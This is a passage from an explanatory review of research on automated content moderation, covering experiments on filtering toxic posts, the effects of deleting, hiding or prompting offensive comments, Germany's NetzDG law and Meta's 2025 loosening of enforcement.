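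Grüning and Katsaros also support their conclusion with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if something changed and if nothing did. A value of 0.1 means that the data are ten times as probable if nothing changed. Most of their values lie between 0.07 and 0.27, which favours the view that the filter had no effect, but these tests cannot rule out small effects. They were run on random samples of 1,000 members to save computing time, and they failed to detect even the filter's main effect. In the second trial, the value for views of offensive comments was 0.1, although the filter had cut those views by 70%.

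The trials are still of practical use to Nextdoor. The company removed nearly all the posts that Perspective rated as offensive, and could not have removed many more, yet its members visited about as often as before. The trials cannot show how people would behave if a filter removed a large amount of abuse that they would otherwise see every day.

### The browser-extension experiment

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues came closer to that situation, without help from any platform. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. Over the next six weeks, for about half of them, it hid posts and comments that scored above 0.3 for toxicity. It usually hid them within half a second and closed the gap on the page. The researchers had told participants that the extension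 might change page content to improve their experience, but not that it would hide toxic content.

The extension hid nearly 7% of the posts and comments that the platforms would have shown. The average toxicity of what people saw in their browsers fell by 73%. The extension did not work on phones, where participants reported spending around 40% of their Twitter and Facebook time, so their total exposure to toxic content fell by less.

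People with the filter spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9%, and 0.6 fewer on YouTube, a fall of 7%. Their time on Twitter did not change significantly. On Facebook they also scrolled past 27% fewer ads. The researchers counted ads hidden by the extension as if people had seen them, so the fall comes from people scrolling less. On Twitter the fall was about 6%, but the evidence for it is weaker. These figures come from the January 2025 version of the paper. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised it in May 2026, and the new abstract describes the same pattern without numbers.

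In this experiment, the number of posts, reposts and reactions such as likes did not clearly rise or fall overall, although Instagram had expected people to speak more freely once the insults were gone. Participants opened 24% fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13% fewer on Twitter. If toxic comments had been keeping them out of discussions, one would expect them to have opened more.

The average toxicity of participants' own writing fell by 0.011 on Facebook and 0.019 on Twitter, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most posts are harmless to begin with, so these small drops amount to 30% of the Facebook average and 25% of the Twitter average. There was no significant change on YouTube. The extension never hid participants' own posts from them, so the improvement was not an artefact of the filter.

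Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that toxicity is contagious. One possible reason is that people who read insults come to regard them as normal. A simpler one is that people can't answer an insult in kind if they don't see it. Both explanations predict fewer insults while the filter is on, but only the first predicts that people will be more civil after it is turned off. In a survey at the end of the study, participants with and without the filter gave similar toxicity ratings to seven sample posts and showed no sign that their standards had changed. But only about half of the participants answered, so the survey could have missed a modest change.

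Some of the activity also moved to other sites. People with the filter spent 1.8 more minutes a day, an increase of 22%, on 38 other sites that the researchers tracked, nearly all of it on other social media such as Reddit. The extension recorded how long they stayed there but not what they wrote. Some of the insults that disappeared from Facebook and Twitter may therefore have moved to Reddit, in which case the improvement on a single platform would overstate the improvement overall. On Twitter, the only platform where the researchers could check, participants with the filter also posted less from mobile devices, so they did not simply switch to their phones to see what was hidden.

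### Curiosity and wellbeing

People spend less time on a platform when it becomes more pleasant. Mark Zuckerberg offered one explanation in 2018, writing that engagement rises as content approaches the limit of what a platform allows, even if people say afterwards that they dislike it. The survey experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which toxic posts made people more likely to open the comments, suggests that hatred arouses more curiosity than swearing. One post expressed hatred of Black people, and the comparison post changed one word so that the sentence read "I hate Mondays". The hateful version raised the share of people who opened the comments by 9.4 percentage points. An insult with a swear word raised it by only 2.8 points compared with "You are very misguided", a difference that could be due to chance.

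People who had seen the hateful post wanted 62 cents more to transcribe a hundred similar posts, for which the average was about $13.60. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out participants from a pilot study. The posts also differed in more than tone, since a declaration of racism is more surprising than a complaint about Mondays. People may have opened the comments to see whether anyone objected.

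A later trial casts doubt on whether people benefit from a filter that makes them click less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. For some of them, a browser extension hid posts and comments with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.33. These users reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression than the others, by 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1 point on a 27-point depression scale. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

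To test whether any gaps in a feed might upset people, the researchers had the extension hide an equal share of posts at random for one comparison group. This had no effect on mental health. They suspect that the harm from hiding toxic posts came from loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations in the group without those posts. People can learn who is around and what they care about even from a rude argument among acquaintances. It fits this explanation that the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from big accounts, and that there was almost none among people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions are organised by topic rather than by acquaintance.

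The result is surprising enough that it needs to be replicated. The sample was small, and the survey at the end of the earlier extension experiment found no significant effect on wellbeing in either direction, although only 384 people took part in it. Neither study focused on people under attack, so while missing a quarrel between friends may make someone lonelier, Maria would not necessarily be happier for reading Dan's insult. Still, the trial undermines the assumption that onlookers must benefit when a platform quietly removes insults from their feeds. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues propose labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or filtering posts from acquaintances more lightly than those from influencers and institutions.

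### Moving toxic posts down

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested downranking during the 2024 American presidential election campaign and for some months afterwards. A browser extension rearranged the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, using five methods, while a control group kept the platforms' own order.

One program, which the researchers gave to 1,400 people, moved toxic posts and comments down the list and constructive ones up. Classifiers scored each item for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the program subtracted points for insults, attacks on identity, moral outrage and similar features. It did not add or remove any items, but it moved the average item by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

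The main outcome was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. This method reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations. A second method, which moved constructive items up without penalising toxic ones, produced no significant reduction. The researchers point out that the two results were not statistically distinguishable, so the difference cannot be confidently attributed to the downranking. The method that did best, by a very small margin, added reliable news and left toxic posts alone.

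Taken together, the five methods narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, which would undo about two and a half years of the gap's recent growth in the United States. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes more a day on X, so rearranging a feed doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, though the difference wasn't significant for the method that downranked toxic posts. The methods had no effect on wellbeing.

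In an earlier experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) also used a browser extension, which moved polarising posts down the feed (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). After ten days the gap in warmth had narrowed by 2.1 degrees, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The two experiments had similar results, and together they suggest that what people see can slightly change how they feel about their opponents. The Nextdoor trials would have missed such a change because they recorded only behaviour.

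Neither experiment establishes whether people who see less abuse write less of it. The ranking challenge leaves the toxicity of participants' own posts to a companion study. Piccardi and colleagues targeted partisan hostility, which can be polite, so their result is weak evidence about a filter for insults under bicycle videos.

### Why the results differ

The most plausible reason the browser extension changed people's writing and the Nextdoor filters did not is that the extension removed far more content. On average, Facebook offered participants in the extension experiment about 71 posts and comments a day, Twitter 187 and YouTube 38. Given the share hidden on each platform, someone who used all three would have missed about 19 items a day, or some 800 in six weeks. The second Nextdoor filter removed, on average, a quarter of an item in 60 days. The extension's low threshold, which also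 caught fairly mild remarks, explains only part of this difference.

The people studied also differed. Those who installed the extension were heavy users, who spent almost an hour a day on the three platforms in their browsers alone, while many Nextdoor members hardly visited. Within the extension experiment, the effects on both engagement and people's own toxicity were larger among participants who had seen more toxic content beforehand. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, the treatment reduced the toxic share of posts seen by the fifth of users who had previously seen the most toxic content, but increased it for the fifth who had seen the least. An average effect near zero could therefore hide opposite changes in two groups. The number of posts people viewed also changed more among heavily exposed users.

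Heavily exposed people may respond more because a filter removes more of what they see, or because they differ in other ways. Perhaps they enjoy a fight and lose interest without one. The experiments can't separate these explanations because past exposure to insults was not randomly assigned.

Nextdoor's norms may also matter, since members use their real names and talk to people they might meet in person. Nextdoor (2024) put reports of harmful content at 0.29% of all content and said that its community moderation removed content in a median time of 5.3 hours. Hiding an insult is unlikely to change anyone's idea of how to behave where nearly everyone is already polite, but it might on Twitter, where strangers argue about politics. Strong norms also leave little for a filter to remove, and hiding 7% of what Nextdoor members see would require hiding inoffensive posts. This explanation is therefore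 hard to tell apart from the first.

The Nextdoor study seems stronger on sample size, with 100,000 people against 742 in the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. Small experiments are more likely to produce large effects by chance, and a 27% fall in Facebook ads alongside a 9% fall in time looks a little too large. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a stricter calculation that allows for each person behaving similarly from day to day, the evidence for a fall in overall engagement became weak. The evidence that people's posts became less toxic remained stronger. The team had also registered their main outcomes in advance, which makes it harder to pick out lucky results afterwards.

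A large sample helps less when the behaviour being studied is rare. Before the second Nextdoor trial began, the control group was already writing 29% more comments per member than the group that would get the filter, probably because a few very prolific writers had been assigned to the control group by chance. The trials also counted the offensive comments people wrote, whereas the extension experiment averaged the toxicity of everything they posted. If someone softens a remark from 0.40 to 0.20, the average falls, but a count of comments above 0.60 stays the same.

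Filtering out much of the abuse people see probably leads those who used to see a lot of it to write somewhat less of their own, at least while the filter is on. Most of the evidence for this comes from one modest experiment, and the size of the effect is uncertain. There is no comparable evidence that filtering makes people take part more. Participation did not measurably change on Nextdoor, and people with the browser extension read fewer discussions.

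That claim could still be true of people who are attacked. The evidence from Wikipedia concerned editors who had received a toxic comment, whereas these experiments mostly measured people who saw one while scrolling. If one member in a thousand stopped posting because of insults and a filter brought that person back, the average over 100,000 members would barely change. To test this, researchers would have to follow people who regularly receive abuse and filter the replies to only some of them.

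Hiding insults from everyone might also prevent quarrels that hiding them from only some users can't, because nobody would see the insults and respond. Kernell and Noh (2026) found in *The AI Referee* that comments on the South Korean site Naver News were less uncivil after it introduced automated measures.

Another explanation Grüning and Katsaros give for their result is that the filters were silent. They note that an earlier study of Facebook comments also found no effect when the platform hid comments without notice, and they recommend telling commenters when a filter acts. Their trials did not test this advice, though it may well be good. The trials randomly varied what members could see, not whether other people could see what those members wrote. If Dan had been in the filtered group on Nextdoor, he would have seen fewer of his neighbours' insults, but everyone in the control group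 could still have seen his. The trials therefore can't show how he would respond if the platform hid his comment, with or without telling him.

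## Deletion notices and warnings: what authors do next

Facebook warns people when it deletes their comments, and may suspend repeat offenders, but it doesn't tell them when it only hides a comment. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two actions and found that people broke fewer rules after Facebook deleted one of their comments but behaved no differently after it hid one. Their data covered 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022.

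### How the Facebook study worked

Comparing people whose comments Facebook deleted with everyone else would be misleading. People who have written a threat are more likely than others to write another, so deletion could seem to make behaviour worse. Facebook could have avoided this problem by choosing at random which comments to delete, but that would have left some threats up.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used Facebook's thresholds instead. Suppose Facebook deletes comments that score at least a hypothetical 0.95 and hides those just below. Dan's comment scores 0.951 and is deleted, while Tom's scores 0.949 and is only hidden. The two comments are about equally bad, and such a small difference in score is almost no evidence of a difference between Dan and Tom. If, over many thousands of comments, people who scored just above the threshold go on to break markedly fewer rules than people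 who scored just below it, deletion is the most likely cause. This method, called regression discontinuity, tests for a sudden jump in behaviour at the threshold.

Because user reports and other systems could override the thresholds, the researchers divided one jump by another:

effect of deletion = jump in later violations / jump in the share of comments deleted.

Suppose the share of deleted comments rises from 20% to 70% at the threshold, while later violations fall from 0.23 to 0.17 per author. The average fall is 0.06, but the threshold changed the outcome for only half of the comments. For those, the estimated effect is −0.06 / 0.5, or −0.12. (These shares are invented too.)

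Two checks supported the method. People whose comments scored on either side of the threshold had behaved alike beforehand, and scores did not bunch just below the threshold, as they might have if people had learned to write comments that narrowly escaped deletion.

### After a deletion

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted a later comment as a violation if Facebook hid or deleted it.

| Later behaviour | Average just below the deletion threshold | Estimated effect of deletion |
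|---|---|---|
| Violations in a thread of 20 or fewer comments | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| All comments in such a thread | 28 | −13 |
| Violations by a first-time offender within 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| All comments and posts by a first-time offender within 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |

Violations fell partly because people wrote less. In short threads, comments fell by almost half and violations by almost two thirds, so a somewhat smaller share of the remaining comments broke the rules. First-time offenders wrote about a third less in the first week and committed about half as many violations.

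Most of the change in short threads came from people other than the author of the deleted comment. When the researchers left out that author's later comments, deletion still cut violations by 0.88 and comments by 7.4. Facebook gave other participants no sign that a comment had been deleted, so they cannot have been reacting to a notice. Perhaps they had nothing to retaliate against, which would fit the browser-extension experiment's evidence that hostility spreads. But Facebook had hidden many of the comments just below the deletion threshold, so most readers would not have seen those either. The warned author may also have stayed out of the thread and stopped provoking people.

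In threads that already had more than 20 comments, deletion had no statistically significant effect. There were far fewer of these threads, and the margin of error was wide enough to include a larger fall in violations than the one in short threads. The study therefore does not show whether deletion works in long threads.

Over 28 days, first-time offenders still had 0.19 fewer violations per person, while their number of comments was no longer significantly lower. This suggests that the warning deterred people from breaking rules without driving them away. However, the 28-day figures are cumulative, and the reduction had already reached 0.20 after 21 days, so most of the improvement may have come in the first three weeks. The recovery in commenting is also uncertain, since the margin of error runs from 10 fewer comments to 6 more.

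Deletions by human moderators seem to have had a similar effect on ChangeMyView, a Reddit community for debating opinions. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* estimated this effect from the unpredictable time moderators take to remove a comment. The method would not work for software that removes comments immediately.

Hiding had no significant effect on threads or authors. For first-time offenders, the estimated change in violations over seven days was +0.007 (margin of error −0.011 to +0.026). This range rules out a reduction close to the one that followed deletion, at least for comments near the hiding threshold. Hiding worse comments might have had more effect.

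The figures for deletion may be too low, because they measure its effect compared with hiding a comment rather than leaving it alone. They may also be too high if authors learned to disguise their threats, since a comment that Facebook's systems missed did not count as a violation. One of the three researchers worked at Meta, and another's laboratory had received gifts from Facebook.

The classifier targeted violence and incitement, not insults such as "Only a moron would fix it like that." Most people know that they shouldn't threaten to injure someone. A person who thinks their insult was fair criticism may resent a warning more than someone who made a threat, and may learn less from it.

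### Asking authors to reconsider

A prompt, unlike a deletion, leaves the decision to the author. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week trial on Twitter with 219,052 users. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time. A randomly chosen half of the users saw a prompt whenever they tried to send an English reply that software rated as offensive. The prompt displayed the reply and let them send, edit or delete it. The other half saw no prompt.

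People sent 69% of these replies as they were, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Of 100 revised replies that the researchers examined, 37 were less offensive than the original, 60 were equally offensive and 3 were more offensive. In 18 of the 100, the author had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks.

People who could receive prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies during the trial, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 sent by people in the other group. The total number of replies did not differ significantly. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that about three quarters of the difference came from replies that people cancelled or made harmless when prompted, and the rest from people attempting fewer offensive replies afterwards. Compared with the other group, 4.3% fewer people in the group with prompts wrote a second reply that qualified for a prompt, and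 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth.

The trial probably overstates the improvement a little, because Twitter used the same software to choose replies for prompting and to count the offensive ones. If someone replaced two letters with asterisks and the software no longer recognised the word, the reply counted as a success. People cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. But those who eventually received five or more prompts responded to the first about as often as those who received only one, so habitual offenders could be persuaded too.

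Replies to the prompted tweets were also slightly less likely to be offensive. Among replies from people outside the trial, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% in the group without prompts. Like the result from short Facebook threads, this suggests that restraining one author can affect other people's comments.

### Guidance before and during writing

Nextdoor tried giving people advice before they wrote anything. *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture* (Kim, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) studied 312 groups that members had set up to continue popular discussions. In a random selection of these groups, each new member saw a page with four short guidelines before entering. Members reported 0.33% of comments in groups with the guidelines and 0.72% in groups without them.

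The comments themselves offer little support for this apparently large improvement. In a separate sample from several months earlier, students labelled 2,000 comments from 100 such groups. They judged 15.9% of comments uncivil in groups with guidelines and 14.3% in groups without, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found slightly fewer actively civil comments in groups with guidelines, 54% compared with 59%. The guidelines may have prevented rare, serious attacks that a sample of this size would miss, or made members less inclined to report one another.

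The reporting figures also have problems. Kim and colleagues say that 0.2% of comments across all the new groups were reported, which is lower than the figure for either half. The figures must come from different samples, or one of them is wrong. Nextdoor also assigned whole groups rather than individual comments, so a few quarrelsome groups could account for much of the difference.

Reddit has tested more specific advice, which appears as someone writes. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 97,616 people who began a post in one of 33 communities. Moderators wrote rules, and software checked drafts for the words or patterns they specified. If a draft broke a rule, the software displayed a message or blocked the post. In a community for questions, for example, it could block a post whose title did not end with a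 question mark.

People with this guidance submitted 13% fewer posts over 28 days, but had 5.8% more posts still up after 72 hours. For example, if people without guidance submitted 100 posts and 40 survived, people with guidance would submit 87 and about 42 would survive. AutoModerator, Reddit's rule-based filter, removed 35% fewer posts, partly because the new tool had stopped them earlier. Other users reported 9.4% fewer posts, while removals by human moderators did not change significantly. People with guidance did not visit more or contribute more in other ways.

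This works well for mistakes that an author is happy to fix and can fix quickly, such as a missing question mark. But someone who has called a neighbour a moron may have intended the insult, and the researchers acknowledge that a rule such as "Be kind" is hard to turn into a text pattern. A classifier or language model could trigger the advice instead, but the trial did not test that.

### Explaining a removal

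Many authors don't understand why a platform removed what they wrote. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a removal. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand the reason, and 29% expressed frustration. A notice may not help much. An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that TikTok's notices cite a violation of the Community Guidelines without identifying the rule.

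Explanations appear to improve later behaviour. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. In the survey, people who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

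Neither study assigned explanations at random. Moderators may explain a rule to someone who has made an honest mistake and say nothing to someone who is plainly looking for a fight. The first person would probably behave better afterwards even without the explanation.

Public explanations of removals may also affect the people who read them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) used 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities to match people who had seen somebody else's removal explained with similar people who had not. Those who had seen an explanation went on to post more. But people who read more threads see more explanations and may also post more, so the result holds only if the matching was very good.

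### Bots and human moderators

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, found signs that people take a rebuke from a program more seriously than one from a person. They studied 11.8 million removal explanations that Reddit moderators and bots posted between 2021 and 2025. They estimated how likely each author was to have "self-censored", meaning the author's posting fell unusually steeply, or to have "resisted", meaning moderators kept having to act. Authors who did neither counted as compliant.

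On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance was 0.045 higher after removals by bots than after removals from moderators' personal accounts, and 0.078 higher than after removals from an account shared by a moderation team. Self-censorship was lower after bot removals, by 0.072 and 0.085 respectively. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally, because it seems to apply a rule rather than express disapproval.

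The difference may have more to do with what bots remove. About 55% of the bots' explanations concerned the author's account, for example because it was too new or had too few votes from other users. Such authors can often comply by waiting. Only 0.5% concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with 3.8% of the explanations from personal accounts. However, the gap between bots and people persisted within each type of violation and was widest for harmful content. Even so, moderators may personally handle the cases that a bot cannot settle, which are likely to involve more stubborn authors.

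Longer explanations were associated with more resistance, especially after harmful content. Moderators probably write more when someone is already arguing with them, so this association is not a good reason for them to explain less.

### When a sanction backfires

Some users can get worse even when average behavior improves. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research on Reddit's 2020 mass ban of communities, after which a small but notable group of users responded with highly toxic comments. According to *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026), such increases in toxicity may be temporary, and many other users leave or become less toxic after a ban.

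Losing a whole community is a much greater grievance than losing one comment. In the Facebook results, violations fell among both first-time and repeat offenders, so backlash is unlikely to be the usual response to a deletion. But if nine people each wrote one fewer insult and a tenth wrote five more, the average number of insults would still fall, even though whoever received the extra five would be worse off.

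### Notice, penalty or disappearance

When Facebook deleted a comment, it also warned the author and could suspend them for a further violation. Any of these elements might have changed the author's behaviour. The other actions combine them differently.

| Action | What happens to the comment | What the author is told | Penalty | Author's later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding on Facebook | It leaves the default view | Nothing | None | No measurable change |
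| Deletion on Facebook, first offence | It disappears | A warning | None yet | 0.12 fewer violations in 7 days |
| Deletion on Facebook, repeat offence | It disappears | A notice | 24-hour suspension | 0.11 fewer violations in the 7 days after the suspension |
| Prompt on Twitter | The author decides | A request to reconsider | None | 4.3% fewer people wrote a second offensive reply |

The notice is probably what matters most to the author. People can't easily learn from a decision they don't know about, which may be why hiding comments had no effect on Facebook. The Twitter trial also shows that a message without any penalty can change behaviour, though only slightly. The much larger effect of deletion on Facebook might come from losing the comment or from the threat of suspension, but the two studies covered different people and offences.

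There is little sign that suspending users reduces violations much more than warning them. Over seven days, violations fell by about the same amount among repeat offenders, whom Facebook suspended, as among first-time offenders, whom it only warned. Over 28 days, the fall was larger for repeat offenders, 0.28 compared with 0.19, but the margins of error overlap. However, the repeat offenders had already ignored at least one warning, so a suspension may have been necessary to get the same result from them.

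A platform could separate these causes with an experiment on comments that it would hide anyway. It would tell a randomly chosen third of the authors nothing, tell another third that it had hidden their comment and why, and give the rest the same notice with a warning that further violations could lead to suspension. The comments would be hidden in all three groups, so readers would be equally protected, which avoids the main objection to deleting threats at random. Nextdoor has already announced notices for people whose content is hidden and a way to appeal, so the necessary tools exist.

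To find out whether removing a comment has an effect of its own, the platform would also have to leave some mild insults up and send their authors the same notice. People, rather than the original classifier, should judge what the authors write over the following months, because authors who have only learned to disguise their insults might otherwise seem more polite. The platform should also count the insults each target receives, because a warning that improves most authors' behavior could still lead one of them to insult Maria again.

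## When a whole platform filters more or less

The experiments on Nextdoor and with browser extensions changed what some people saw but left the platform the same for everyone else. Changing the filter for everyone may have a different effect, because people also respond to what others see, write and get away with.

### What a trial on some users can miss

Suppose Dan insults people to entertain an audience. To use invented numbers, he writes ten insults a month when everyone can read them and six when nobody can, and he doesn't care what the platform hides from his own feed. In a trial, the platform hides insults from a random half of its users. Half of Dan's readers still see his insults, so he writes eight a month whichever group he is in. The trial therefore finds no effect on people like him, even though hiding insults from everyone would reduce his monthly total from ten to six.

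As a formula, let y(f, s) be the number of insults a person writes, where f is 1 if the platform filters that person's own feed and 0 if it doesn't, and s is the share of other users who have the filter. Then

effect in the trial = y(1, ½) − y(0, ½) = 8 − 8 = 0

effect of filtering for everyone = y(1, 1) − y(0, 0) = 6 − 10 = −4.

A trial may also understate a filter's effect on norms, because newcomers learn what is acceptable from other members, half of whom still read and answer insults during the trial. It also includes only people who already use the platform, so it misses anyone who would have joined a politer one. But a trial can also make a filter look better than it is, because people have more reason to learn to disguise their insults when the filter hides them from everyone than when it hides them from half the audience.

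Tessa and colleagues argue that moderation decisions that work individually don't necessarily add up to a good strategy for a whole platform. In their simulations, a program that kept checking the state of the platform and adjusting its actions balanced competing goals better than the alternatives, and helped the platform recover from a sudden surge of abuse. But the simulations relied on effects estimated in earlier studies, so they can't show any effect on norms that those studies missed.

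When a rule changes for everyone, researchers have no unaffected control group and need a substitute. For example, the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter* compares tweets about migration in Germany, which had passed a law against online hate, with those in Austria, where the law did not apply. Smirnov and colleagues used the same method, called difference-in-differences, to study insulted Wikipedia editors. It gives the right answer only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

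### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

The German law was the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which parliament passed in June 2017. From 1 October that year it required social networks to delete "obviously illegal" content within 24 hours of a report, according to Eurozine's *No freedom to hate*, and networks that failed to remove hateful posts risked fines. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, defended it by arguing that abuse silences people, as Instagram was also arguing at the time. The law does not require networks to use software, and the 24-hour period begins when a user reports the content. Its effects are therefore evidence about stricter removal in general rather than automated moderation alone.

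Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, conclude that the law "transformed social media discourse", but their estimates are more modest. In their October 2023 version, the law was associated with a 4% reduction in the toxicity of far-right users' tweets about refugees. An average toxicity score of 0.25, for example, would have fallen to 0.24. The average could fall because users wrote more mildly, or just because Twitter deleted the worst tweets.

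The researchers also looked for an effect on hate crime. They reasoned that if online hate leads to violence, a law against it should reduce violence most where more people had been reading it. In an earlier version of the paper, Jiménez Durán and colleagues report that attacks on refugees fell in towns with more far-right Facebook users. They later summarized the effect as a 1% reduction in anti-refugee hate crimes for every standard deviation of exposure. Even a small reduction in violence matters, and no experiment on a browser extension could have detected it.

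The law took effect a week after an election in which the far-right party AfD entered the federal parliament, and at a time when far fewer refugees were arriving than in 2015. Comparing towns removes the influence of these changes only if they affected all towns equally. If anger about refugees was fading fastest in the towns where it had been strongest, hate crimes there would have fallen more even without the law.

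The study also found that people used the moderated platforms more. This is some of the best evidence for Instagram's hope that a filter attracts people. In the browser-extension experiment, by contrast, people with the filter spent less time on Facebook and more on Reddit. One possible reason for the difference is that NetzDG applied to the major networks together, so people who wanted to see insults had fewer large sites to move to. But greater use of a platform doesn't show that the targets of abuse began to speak.

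It is much less clear whether the platforms deleted the right posts. According to the University of Mannheim, the German government's evaluation in September 2020 found too little data to judge the quality of their decisions. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) use the NetzDG results to argue for moderation under clear and narrow rules, but they concede that removing posts may distort online speech. They suggest that language models could soften hateful wording instead. If a model reworded Dan's remark as "That's a poor way to fix a chain", it would keep his criticism, but he might object that he hadn't written it.

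### Facebook tightens, then loosens

By Facebook's own measure, the share of content views that were of hate speech fell by about 70% during its stricter years. It was between 0.10% and 0.11% when the company first published it, and 0.03% by November 2021, according to Davis and Bhattacharyya. Meta had improved its classifiers, but it was also removing whole accounts, pages and groups, so the fall isn't due to comment filters alone.

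Magdalena Wojcieszak, a professor of communication, found that Meta's stricter moderation before the 2020 American election cut exposure to misinformation by 72% but did not change political attitudes or reduce polarization (Christopher, *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*). Insults may affect people differently from misinformation, but the finding suggests that reducing exposure does not necessarily change what people think.

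On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it had been enforcing its rules too heavily and would loosen them. Mark Zuckerberg called this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent people's posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), software would still look for illegal content and severe violations, but Meta would rely more on user reports for lesser ones. It switched off systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before removing content. For teenagers, it would continue to hide bullying without waiting for a report.

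Meta made other changes at about the same time. It rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. It also ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and began recommending political content more actively. An increase in abuse could therefore come from weaker filters, laxer rules or larger audiences for political arguments.

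Automated systems removed 17.2 million pieces of content in the six months after the change, down from 35 million in the six months before, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. User reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if every additional report had led to a removal, the increase would have offset less than 3% of the drop.

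Meta published figures on mistakes and the prevalence of bullying in several reports, including *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Period | Wrongful removals | Prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Perhaps 10% to 20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| January to March 2025 | Half as many in the United States | 0.07–0.08% |
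| April to June 2025 | Down by more than 75% in the United States since the effort began | No notable change |
| July to September 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook and under 13% on Instagram, worldwide | Higher, largely because Meta changed how reviewers label samples |
| October to December 2025 | Steady rate, except that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives | No notable change |
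| January to June 2026 | About 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram, worldwide, at the end of the period | No notable change |

Some of the fall in mistakes would have come simply from removing fewer comments. Suppose software removes 100 comments, 15 of them wrongly. If it removes only 50 and is wrong just as often, its mistakes fall by half. To cut them by 75%, it would also have to raise the share of removals that are correct from 85% to 92.5%. So if American removals fell by about half, Meta's figures suggest that the remaining removals became more accurate too, though it is unclear by how much because the estimate for the end of 2024 was so rough.

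The rise in bullying early in 2025 was small, at roughly one more view in every 10,000, but it was an increase of about 15%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of graphic violence, a separate category, rose much more on Facebook, from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed the latest increase to real-world events, but it acknowledged that its effort to reduce mistakes had contributed to the rise in 2025, so Zuckerberg's trade-off was real for at least that category.

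Meta has an interest in showing that it could loosen its filters without harm, and it writes the rules, draws the samples and labels them. According to the bullying page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, prevalence covers only bullying that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context, so much of what Maria might find hurtful would never count. Meta's hate speech figures from before and after January 2025 are based on different rules. Meta also planned to use AI in measuring prevalence from its next reports after March 2026, which makes the newest figures harder to compare with older ones.

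### Abuse of politicians on Facebook

An outside count found much worse results. On 9 June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) reported that hateful comments aimed at members of Congress on Facebook had more than quadrupled. According to *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026), a WIRED article, CCDH researchers chose the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. They collected nearly 8 million comments on their posts from the six months before and the six months after Meta's change.

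Language models then looked for comments that probably broke Meta's current rules on violence, hateful conduct or bullying. Using the current rules for both periods was a sensible choice, because the rewriting of the rules could not by itself create a difference. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, and a manual check found them about 79% accurate, Ynetnews reports. CCDH's headline numbers leave out how much the total number of comments grew, which makes a considerable difference:

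| Kind of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Growth | Per 10,000 comments, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 8 and 14 |
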